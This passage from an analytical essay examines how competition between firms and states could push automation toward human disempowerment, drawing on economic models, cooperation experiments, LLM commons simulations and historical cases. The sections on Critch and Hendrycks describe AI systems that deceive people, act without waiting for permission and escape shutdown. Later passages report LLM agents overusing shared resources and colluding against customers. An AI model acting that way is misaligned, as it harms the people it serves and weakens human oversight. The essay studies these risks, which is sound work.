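If other machine firms bought everything that laid-off workers used to buy, ℓ would be zero in the example. The ten firms would automate 70% of their jobs, which is slightly more than in the trap but would also be the best level for them. Workers would lose their pay as before, but owners would lose nothing. Firms in this closed machine economy would therefore have no reason to support a tax on automation, whereas firms in the trap have a reason to support one if they get the money back.

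The trap could still come first and the closed economy later. In the trap, over-automation costs each firm about $5,000 per job, the difference between $6,100 and $1,200. This cost depends on the square of the gap between the actual and the best level of automation, so if machine buyers replaced half of the lost sales, it would fall by three quarters, to about $1,200. The firms' interest in a remedy would shrink by the same proportion while they were still half as dependent on human buyers as before, so owners would be the workers' allies mainly at the beginning.

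Profits could show which argument fits. Falk and Tsoukalas say that mass layoffs combined with falling profits would be a sign of the trap, since cheaper production normally raises profits. If profits rose instead, that would suggest firms had found other customers, such as machine firms, governments or rich households.

### Why states might race

If only one country taxed automation, the tax might drive automation abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore suggest international agreements, or border charges like those in climate policy. But governments also compete with one another, and they may fear a rival's progress more than job losses at home.

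*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams, which could be companies or states, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Care slows a team down, so its position in the race is its skill minus its care. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

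Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that e is 1 and that skill is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4. The model then gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
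|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's skill | 23% | 45% |

The risk is higher when there are more teams and when they know more about their own and each other's skill. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows without risking a loss. For example, if it leads by 0.3 and chooses a care level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by cutting its own care to 0.1. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill has less reason to cut corners, because a small cut would probably not change who wins.

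In all six cases the most skilful team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so the cuts in safety add risk without changing the winner. When two teams know everything, each has an even chance of being the more skilful one before the race starts, but together they lose 23% of the value of winning by cutting safety.

Less hostility would lower the risk. If hostility (e) were 0.5 instead of 1, five teams that knew nothing about anyone's skill would all take full precautions. But if skill mattered less and ranged only from 0 to 1, even two such teams would face a 50% risk at full hostility.

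The model assumes that the race has one finishing line, that the winner's choices determine the outcome for everyone, and that the teams cannot make binding agreements. It concerns a sudden accident, whereas disempowerment would be a slow loss of influence. The reasoning applies most easily where speed decides a contest, as when two armies consider letting software choose targets without waiting for an officer's approval. It fits economic growth less well, because a country can be second in GDP for decades and remain secure and prosperous.

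### The price of holding back

A government considering limits on AI would want to know what it would give up. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compared two extreme futures up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI systems can completely replace workers and researchers, and firms can copy these systems as needed. Research drives long-run growth in the model, and the supply of researchers depends on population size in Tool World and on computing power in Agent World.

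Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of simulations, when the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. By 2045, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's according to the report's key findings, or about three times as large according to its introduction. A steady difference of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, so the higher ratios probably reflect the explosive cases.

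Sytsma also estimates that the benefits of restraint, such as safety or a fairer distribution, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, to justify staying in Tool World until 2045. Spread evenly over the 20 years, ignoring interest, that would be 6% to 14% of a year's GDP each year.

These figures assume that Agent World is safe and that the transition costs little, so they are an upper estimate of the output lost through restraint. They also measure output, and Agent World is the future in which output depends least on people. If its economy were 3.6 times as large as Tool World's but people received only a quarter of what it produced, they would have less than if they received everything produced in Tool World.

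The comparison is also between two whole worlds. A country that held back alone could buy cheap goods from countries that did not, which would make holding back less of a sacrifice, but it might also face rivals with larger economies and better-equipped armies. That threat could lead a government to automate even if it thought its own people and its rivals' people would be better off in Tool World.

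### Selection without anyone choosing

The managers and governments in these models compare outcomes and choose. A harmful course might also continue because organisations that refuse it shrink. Pueyo, for example, argues that competition favours the firms that pay people least.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one such process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, software first advises managers and then replaces them, including chief executives. Companies with fewer people in charge negotiate and react faster, so they grow at the expense of the others. The automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

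In Critch's story, board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them satisfied. By the time everybody agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the result does not depend much on who plays which part. If one director insists on human approval for large contracts, her company loses business and another takes its place. Persuading that director, or making her company's AI more trustworthy, would therefore do little good unless the same happened at most other companies.

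Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, generalized the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs, even without genes, wherever things differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do well.

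Hendrycks expects companies and armies to favour systems that take over human roles, gain influence, and deceive people when deception brings an advantage. A system that never misled a customer or always waited for permission would often lose to one without those limits. This can happen even if no engineer wants a deceptive system, as long as buyers reward the results and do not look closely at how the system got them.

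The argument gives a reason to expect selection pressure but doesn't establish how strong it is. Selection is strongest when many versions compete and the less successful ones disappear quickly. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they choose deliberately which versions to release. Deliberate selection can favour obedience, as it has in dog breeding. Hendrycks worries, however, that competition limits how much weight a company can give to obedience when another trait sells better.

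Selection should be weaker still among states, because there are only about 200 of them and very few have disappeared through conquest since 1945. But states copy one another's weapons and policies, so a practice can spread without any state disappearing.

### How laws and treaties change what survives

The main objection to the selection argument is that people influence what succeeds. A factory that dumps its waste in a river has lower costs than one that treats it. But if inspectors catch the polluter and the fine exceeds what it saved, the clean factory survives, even though competition is just as intense.

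The same could apply to Critch's companies. Suppose firms that don't require human approval for large decisions grow by 8% a year and firms that require it grow by 5%. An annual charge of 4% of capital on the first group would cut their growth to 4%, and the firms that kept people in charge would then grow faster. Hendrycks accepts the principle, and his proposals include institutions that reward cooperation and limits on what AI systems may do.

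A country can impose such a charge on the firms in its territory, but there is no world government to impose one on countries, so they have to agree to limits. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that rivals have done this with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and to eliminate a class of missiles. These agreements required only that both sides prefer a limit to an unlimited race.

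Inspection made such limits easier to trust. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say nobody has a comparable test for AI. Researchers cannot yet examine a model and prove to a suspicious rival what the model will do. Companies rather than governments lead AI development, and the technology may change considerably while diplomats negotiate. Treaties can also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

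Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not yet ready for AI, and they recommend research on verification. They also discuss less demanding measures, such as openness about military AI projects without agreed limits. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that openness may add to the danger, since teams in its model take more risks when they know one another's skill. But treaty inspectors would need to check each side's precautions, not its skill. If a state could see that its rival was taking precautions, and could respond when the rival was not, the state would have less to fear from taking precautions itself.

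## What experiments show about groups facing a shared loss

The firms and governments in formal models choose whatever pays them best. But real people sometimes keep promises that cost them money, and sometimes ruin a deal that would have paid them well. Researchers study this by giving groups real money, warning them of a loss, letting them pay to prevent it, and changing one rule at a time. The main experiments with people simulate climate change or overuse of a resource, and none involves AI.

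### How likely the loss has to be

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group. The players knew the chance from the start.

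An equal share of the €120 is €20, so a player who pays it keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%.

About half the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, and nearly all fell short at the lower risks. At 10%, paying would have cost people more than it saved, so those failures don't show that people cannot cooperate. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because each member gave up a sure €20 for a much smaller average payout. For AI, these results suggest that people who think disempowerment is unlikely may refuse to give up much to prevent it, even if they are able to cooperate.

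Communication helps groups avoid a shared loss. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game in which players announced targets and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Nine out of ten groups reached a known target of A$120. The game also differed in other ways, such as the certainty that a group that failed would lose 90% of its remaining money, so the pledges may not explain the whole improvement. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups, but that committed free riders ignored it.

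### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when a group doesn't know how much it has to pay. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

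When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, somewhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, every group suffered the loss. On average, these groups proposed buying 166 chips but bought 77.

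The difference comes from how much a student gains by buying one more chip. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else is buying 15. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (its price, less the €0.05 it would have earned her) but loses €15. If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip reduces the chance of loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. It is worth ten times as much to the whole group, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought all 20 chips, but each student does better by holding back. Uncertainty therefore turns a coordination problem, which talking can solve, into the same kind of problem as the layoff trap.

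In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Holding back starts to pay when the range of possible thresholds is wider than

loss ÷ net cost of one more chip = 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

They then compared five ranges, with ten groups for each:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
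|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 stopped every group from succeeding.

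For AI, the threshold might be the share of jobs or government decisions that machines could take over before people lost the power to reverse the change. Nobody knows that share even roughly, so a country that automates a little more can always hope it is still below the threshold. People may also lose influence gradually, with no sharp threshold. That would probably make cooperation even harder, since earlier work that Hurlstone and colleagues review found that people contribute less with no threshold than with an uncertain one.

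The formula also implies that larger losses favor cooperation. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, players would not gain by holding back unless the range was wider than about 158 chips, so groups facing a range of 100 to 200 would have a reason to cooperate. Permanent disempowerment would be a very large loss, but players would have to believe that it would fall on them, and none of these experiments tested a loss above €20.

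### Whether a warning halfway through helps

Better measurement could narrow the uncertainty before it is too late. Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups at the start that the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, and surprised them in round six with a narrower range. The table shows how many groups paid in at least $120, the average threshold:

| What the group knew | Groups that reached $120 |
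|---|---|
| The threshold is $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | 7 of 10 |

The vague warning made almost no difference. The precise one seems to have helped. It clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid in the $132 ($22 each) that would have made them completely safe. The average was $124, which leaves about a one-in-three risk of the loss.

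A government that waited for warning signs about AI would need them to be precise and to arrive while it could still act. The players in this game could pay as much in round ten as in round one, but people losing influence to machines might be less able to act the longer they waited.

### Why binding votes succeed where goodwill fails

In the games described so far, the people who hold back share in the loss. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which the loss falls on later groups. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five, called a generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another.

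When everyone decided alone, 68% of people generously took no more than their fair share of 10 units, although they earned nothing by leaving the rest. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation arrived intact, and none was left by the fourth. One person who takes 20 units can ruin a pool even if the other four take only 10 each, because together they use 60 units instead of the 50 that five fair shares would use.

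The researchers then had each generation vote on how much to take. Everyone received the median, or middle, of the five amounts voted for. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

Voting succeeded partly because it needs only three of the five people to be restrained. If each person has a 68% chance of being restrained, at least three will be 81% of the time, but all five will be only 15% of the time. People also showed more restraint under voting, with 88% choosing a fair share or less, probably because they no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of them.

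The vote has to bind everybody to protect the pool reliably. In another version of the experiment, the vote bound only three of the five participants, and the other two could take what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated long sequences of generations from their participants' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. A national limit on automation would face the same difficulty if firms abroad could ignore it.

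Voting may also help when people don't know the exact limit. Balmford, Marino and Hauser repeated the game online with 415 people in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023). Some knew that the limit was 40 units, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. With voting, 88% of generations left a full pool when they knew the limit and 85% did when they knew only the range. Without voting, the figures were 17% and 23%.

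This result is weaker than it looks, because the actual limit was always 40. A group that took exactly 40 units counted as a success, even though its members couldn't rule out a limit of 30. To be safe, the group would have had to take no more than 30.

Measures milder than a binding vote are less effective. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish one another, but this only partly sustained cooperation over several generations.

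### From students to states

These experiments are good evidence about which rules help, because researchers can change one rule and keep the rest of a game the same. They are much weaker evidence about how often governments would succeed. A student who pays €6 to avoid losing €15 decides within one session and spends only her own money. A government would have to hold back for decades, through several changes of leadership, and much of the cost would fall on firms and voters who might not agree. Balmford and colleagues note an earlier finding that cooperation can fall when elected representatives decide for a group.

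Cooperation also depends on the size of the sacrifice. In the online voting game, taking 8 units instead of 20 cost a participant 60 cents. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the share of the pool that a generation could safely take, each cut of ten percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points. Voters might be less generous if restraint cost them a large part of their income.

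The players also start out as equals in most of these games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three of six players pay the maximum for three rounds, which left them poorer than the other three, who paid nothing. Once everyone could choose freely, the richer players still paid less. Groups did much better if the players could make pledges, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor were willing to trust them.

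The problem is harder if some players would not share the loss at all, such as investors who expected to keep control of the machines. If a few of the ten students in the poker-chip game would lose nothing when the group fell short of 150 chips, they would have no selfish reason to buy any. If two of them bought none, the other eight could still reach 150 for just under €10 each, which is less than the €15 they would lose. If three bought none, the other seven could buy only 140 chips, and the group would fail however well those seven cooperated.

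A binding vote could overrule these three students, as it overruled the greedy minority in Hauser's game. But each of Hauser's players had one vote and could not buy another. Owners of automated firms could spend their profits on lobbying, and no vote binds the world's most powerful states.

### When the players are AI agents

If firms and governments hand their decisions to AI, the players facing a shared loss might be machines. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this with GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five copies of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each decides privately how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double every month, up to the 100-ton limit, so the five can safely catch a total of 50 tons a month. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses.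 Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture and a polluted river.

Most models never sustained the resource for the full 12 months, and several usually destroyed it in the first month. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. When the researchers added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o succeeded in only 5. Communication mattered for the machines as well, since agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%.

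Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight more than greed. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch lasted longer. Survival increased by an average of four months when each agent was reminded what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The researchers present this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning, but the reminder also gave the agents the safe limit, so the information alone may have helped.

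All these models are long out of date, and newer ones are much better at arithmetic and planning, but overuse has continued. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), language-model agents drew too much from a shared energy supply and defeated their own goals. The study also calculated what a single planner would do, to check whether the agents could have sustained the supply.

In GovSim, every agent had the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduced a version in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. This is closer to a world where one company or state controls the most capable machines.

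Better cooperation between AI agents would not necessarily protect people. No human depends on the fish in GovSim, so the agents could manage the lake perfectly without benefiting anyone else. Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm people, as when sellers collude against their customers. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites market experiments in which language models colluded or divided up a market without being explicitly told to.

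## Farming and early industry: cases where production rose and people fared worse

Societies have kept to ways of producing that raised output but seem to have left people worse off for generations. The two best-documented cases are the shift from foraging to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, and British industrialisation between about 1780 and 1840. Writers on automation also often cite the horse, which farmers stopped needing once they had tractors.

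### Shorter and sicker farmers

A field of grain feeds more people than the same area of wild land, and people invented farming independently in at least six places, according to *Spread of the cycles*. In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of regional studies, *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, which cast doubt on whether farming improved people's diets. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, research in that decade widely found that adults became shorter and bone disease more common when farming arrived, and later studies have largely agreed.

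Height is a rough record of childhood health, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. Teeth are another record, because hunger or illness that interrupts a child's growth leaves a permanent band of thin enamel. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* reviews studies which found that the share of people with these bands in the Nile basin rose from about 40% to 70% with the arrival of farming. The share was about 40% at Kerma in Nubia by 1720–1550 BC, but that was a different community, so the lower figure may not be a recovery.

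The decline in height was common. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found it in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. But in some regions height stayed the same or rose, and several of the more complicated cases involve wet rice, which gives higher yields.

In Europe, part of the decline in height may be genetic. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found from ancient DNA that hunter-gatherers there carried genes for greater height than the early farmers did. As farmers from Anatolia replaced them or had children with them, average height would have fallen even if every child had eaten well. To allow for this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their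 bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. The table gives the results relative to the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers.

| Period | People measured | Height compared with Neolithic people, allowing for DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 23 | +3.8 cm |
| Neolithic | 46 | 0 |
| Copper Age | 60 | +2.0 cm |
| Bronze Age | 31 | +2.7 cm |
| Iron Age | 7 | +3.3 cm |

If farming had made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 3.8 cm about 4% of the time. But the DNA score explained only 8% of the variation in height, so it probably missed some of the genetic difference between the groups. When Marciniak and colleagues adjusted for ancestry more broadly, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 12% of the time. With the same adjustment, Neolithic people were only 0.4 cm shorter than people of the later periods combined. The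 sample therefore gives moderate support for a decline and, after this adjustment, almost none for a recovery.

In a larger sample of 407 adults from central and south-eastern Europe, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) describe poor growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual improvement (*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*). *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the changes seen among the first farmers around the central Mediterranean were part of trends that ran for millennia before and after the switch to farming. In many regions, people had already become smaller before they took up farming, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, so farming may have worsened an existing decline.

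### Why skeletons can mislead

In 1992, the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues explained how skeletons can badly mislead archaeologists about the health of the living, a problem known as the osteological paradox. People who died at 20 were probably sicker than those who lived past 20, so a cemetery is a biased sample of every age group. The marks that illness leaves on bone also take time to form, so a marked skeleton belongs to someone who survived the illness for a while.

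Suppose an infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 80 die within days, before the infection can mark their bones, and 20 survive with marked bones. In the second, 20 die that quickly and 80 survive with marked bones. An archaeologist who later digs up all 200 will find marks on 20% of the skeletons from the first village and 80% from the second, and could easily conclude that the second village was less healthy.

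Height has a similar weakness. If farming kept alive sickly children who would have died in a foraging band, some of them would have grown into short adults. Average height would then have fallen because fewer children died.

In their July 2026 review, *From Optimism to Opportunity*, McFadden, Anderson and colleagues complain that many researchers mention the paradox and then interpret skeletons as they did before. They recommend simulating whole populations on a computer, so that researchers know how healthy each simulated person was and can compare that with what they would infer from the resulting cemetery.

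Some findings support the usual reading of the marks. McFadden and colleagues cite a study of Ancestral Puebloans, in the American Southwest, in which people with damaged enamel had a higher risk of death at a given age. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, found that such lesions predict markers of immune function in living adults. Ancient DNA can reveal infections that left no mark. *Identification of microbial pathogens in Neolithic Scandinavian humans* reports salmonella in two people and several species of *Yersinia*, the group of bacteria that includes plague, in others. That study covered only 38 people, too few to establish how common the infections were.

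The paradox makes the size of the decline very uncertain, and farmers may have been no less healthy than foragers. A stronger test would use evidence that doesn't come from skeletons.

### Less food for an hour's work

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) compared how much food people got for an hour of foraging and an hour of farming, using records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools. He included the time spent husking and grinding grain, as well as the work of growing grain that later rotted in storage or was used as seed. Foraging returned about 1,660 kilocalories an hour and farming about 1,040. A family that needs 10,000 kilocalories a day could therefore live on about six hours of foraging but would need nearly ten hours of farming.

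Bowles's foraging figures vary widely and come from few groups, but most of the likely errors favour farming. Recent farmers have metal axes and better crops than the first farmers had. People can eat 76% of a harvest of modern einkorn wheat, compared with 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn. Recent foragers also live on poorer land, since farmers took the best of it. Bowles left out motor vehicles and guns, and he raised the farmers' yields by 8% because early farmers probably had more land.

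Farming was also riskier, because a family that lived on two crops could lose most of its food in one bad season, while foragers ate many plants and animals that seldom all failed together. Bowles estimates that risk made food worth 8% less to farmers and 2% less to foragers than a steady supply of the same average amount.

Farming may also have reduced free time. The Agta of the Philippines both forage and farm, and those who farm more have less sedentary leisure, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Low yields alone do not explain early farmers' poor health. Bowles noted in New Scientist (2011) that they could have been sick because they lived close to one another and to their animals.

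### How farmers could be less healthy and more numerous

A forager can gain from farming a little even if farming yields less food per hour on average than foraging. Suppose a family gets 2,500 kilocalories from an hour of hunting in a good place but only 700 from its last hour of digging up roots. If it spends that last hour tending grain instead, which yields 1,000 kilocalories, it eats better. This explains part-time farming, which was widespread, but not why people gave up foraging almost completely. A family that farms most of the day has already dropped its least productive foraging, so to farm more it would have to give up the 2,500-kilocalorie hour.

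Bowles suggests that a few groups became full-time farmers where local conditions made it worthwhile, and then outgrew or displaced their neighbours. Foragers who often move camp have to carry their small children, so they have reason to space births. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes that births come closer together in settled communities. Farmers also had more people who could fight, and they had reason to invest in weapons because they had stores and livestock to defend.

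An invented example shows how such a group could grow while its children's health got worse. A foraging woman has four children and half die before adulthood, so two survive and the population stays the same size. A farming woman has six and 60% die before adulthood, so an average of 2.4 survive. The farming population grows by 20% each generation even though its children are more likely to die young. After 13 generations, or a little over three centuries, it is more than ten times as large.

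By then they could not easily go back. A valley that had enough wild food for 1,000 people when they started farming might now have 10,000 people depending on its fields. A family that preferred foraging would find the game hunted out and the best land under grain, and if everybody tried it, nine out of ten would have to leave or starve. The change was reversible while numbers were still small, and *Spread of the cycles* cites groups that did return to foraging. But people would have needed to recognise the trap within those first few centuries, and nobody then could have compared their own health with that of ancestors ten generations back.

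Farming is the clearest historical case of the selection process that Critch and Hendrycks fear from AI, because it spread without anyone deciding that people should live that way. Its spread also shows that population growth, like output growth, is a poor measure of welfare.

The later recovery has no single agreed cause. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* proposes that milk helped in some regions, once more adults had inherited the ability to digest it and got more calories from their herds. Migration also brought taller people into Europe during the Bronze Age. Neither explanation involves a society recognizing the harm and deciding to reverse it.

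### Engels' pause in Britain

The evidence is much better for Britain's first industrial decades, which left written records of wages and prices. Economic historian Robert Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

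His annual growth rates show when the two came apart:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The difference went mainly to profits. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to about 60% by 1900. As labour's share fell, profits grew from 20% of income to more than 40%, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

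Consumption rose very slowly, by 12% in 60 years, but it did rise, so it does not on its own show that workers fared worse. They may have worked longer hours to consume more. Allen mentions research by Hans-Joachim Voth suggesting that the working year got longer, but does not adjust his figures for this. If people worked 12% more hours, their hourly pay did not rise. Many also moved to towns that had been built as cheaply as possible.

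Historians have looked for signs of worse health in the recorded heights of soldiers and convicts. Many of these series show that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born before them, but historians dispute when the decline began and how large it was. The army relied on volunteers, so if better-fed men could increasingly find good work elsewhere, recruits would have become shorter even if the average man had not. Cemetery evidence has a similar bias, because it also comes from people who were not typical.

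### The rival wage figures

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this account. He estimates that wages grew faster and output grew more slowly than Allen thinks, so workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. His conclusion depends on both estimates, because if output had also grown faster, owners could still have taken most of the gain.

The dispute over wages is about prices. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but thinks other parts are worse than the older series. When he combined the data he thought best from each, the result was much closer to the older series. He also reran his analysis with Clark's wage index and still found a pause, although labour's share fell by less.

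The dispute about output depends on how much property owners earned in 1801. Clark's figure is much higher than the older one, which makes later growth look slower. He based his estimate partly on rents for newly let property, and concluded that owners had hidden more income from the tax collector than earlier historians believed. Allen objects that new rents are misleading when prices are rising. If a new tenant in 1801 paid £12 for a house while nine neighbours on older leases still paid £9 each, the average rent was £9.30, and an estimate based on the new lease would be nearly 30% too high.

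This is a strong objection to Clark's output figures, but Allen is a party to the dispute. The pause in wages is more certain than how much owners gained at workers' expense, because the pause appears with either man's wage index.

### Why the pause lasted and why it ended

Owners had no reason to change course while their profits were rising. A weaver who disliked the factory could look for other work, but that would not have raised wages across the country. Most working men could not vote. In the eighteenth century only the Low Countries had wages comparable to Britain's, so few workers could expect to do better by moving to another part of Europe or Asia.

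Allen explains both the pause and its end with a model in which machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other. He estimates that if capital had become 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms would have used only about 2% more of it per worker. Each new factory job required a machine, a house, a street and a drain, none of which could replace the worker.

The inventions of the period made investment very profitable, but Britain had too little capital to make full use of them. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from owners. Allen estimates that landlords saved about 14% of their rents and capitalists about 20% of their profits:

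share of income invested = 0.138 × (rent share) + 0.196 × (profit share)

With rents and profits each at 20% of national income, this gives investment of about 7%. With profits at 40% and rents at 10%, it gives about 9%. The shift of income towards owners therefore paid for more building. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to go with the new technology. After that, rising productivity raised wages too.

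Allen also used the model to test two older theories. Marx thought that machines kept wages down by replacing workers. Without the inventions, the model shows no growth and no rise in inequality, so technology was necessary for the pause. Malthus blamed population growth. Without it, wages in the model rise almost in step with output, because less saving is needed to equip new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

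Other historians put more weight on events outside the model. War and bad harvests made food expensive around 1800, tariffs called the Corn Laws kept it expensive until 1846, and cheap American grain arrived after 1870. The grain came too late to explain the recovery, since wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860. The end of the Corn Laws fits the timing better. Trade unions, factory laws and a wider vote may have helped later in the century.

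Allen fitted the model only to how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduces the timing of the change. This supports the model, but there is only one turning point to explain, and cheaper food could have contributed to it even if capital mattered more.

For the argument about AI, how long wages stalled matters as much as why. A man who started work in 1780 would have seen very little improvement by the time he died. Economists cite the industrial revolution as proof that workers gain from new machines, which is true over a century but was not true within his lifetime.

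### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that workers would recover a second time. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes a 1982 article in which he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were starting to replace mental work. He expected people to stop being the most important factor in production. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) compared workers to farm horses, whose role shrank until tractors replaced them.

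American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse's feed is the nearest thing it has to a wage. Once a tractor could plough a field for less than the feed cost, a farmer saved money by selling the team, so nobody had to decide that there should be fewer horses. He could also plant wheat where he had grown their oats. Breeders raised fewer foals, and many older animals went to slaughter.

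For most of the nineteenth century, steam power increased the demand for horses, because railways brought more goods to stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Farmers also used horses to pull the new mechanical reapers. Someone writing in 1900 could have pointed to a century in which the numbers of machines and horses had both grown, with no sign that machines would later replace horses. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages similarly rise during automation and then suddenly collapse.

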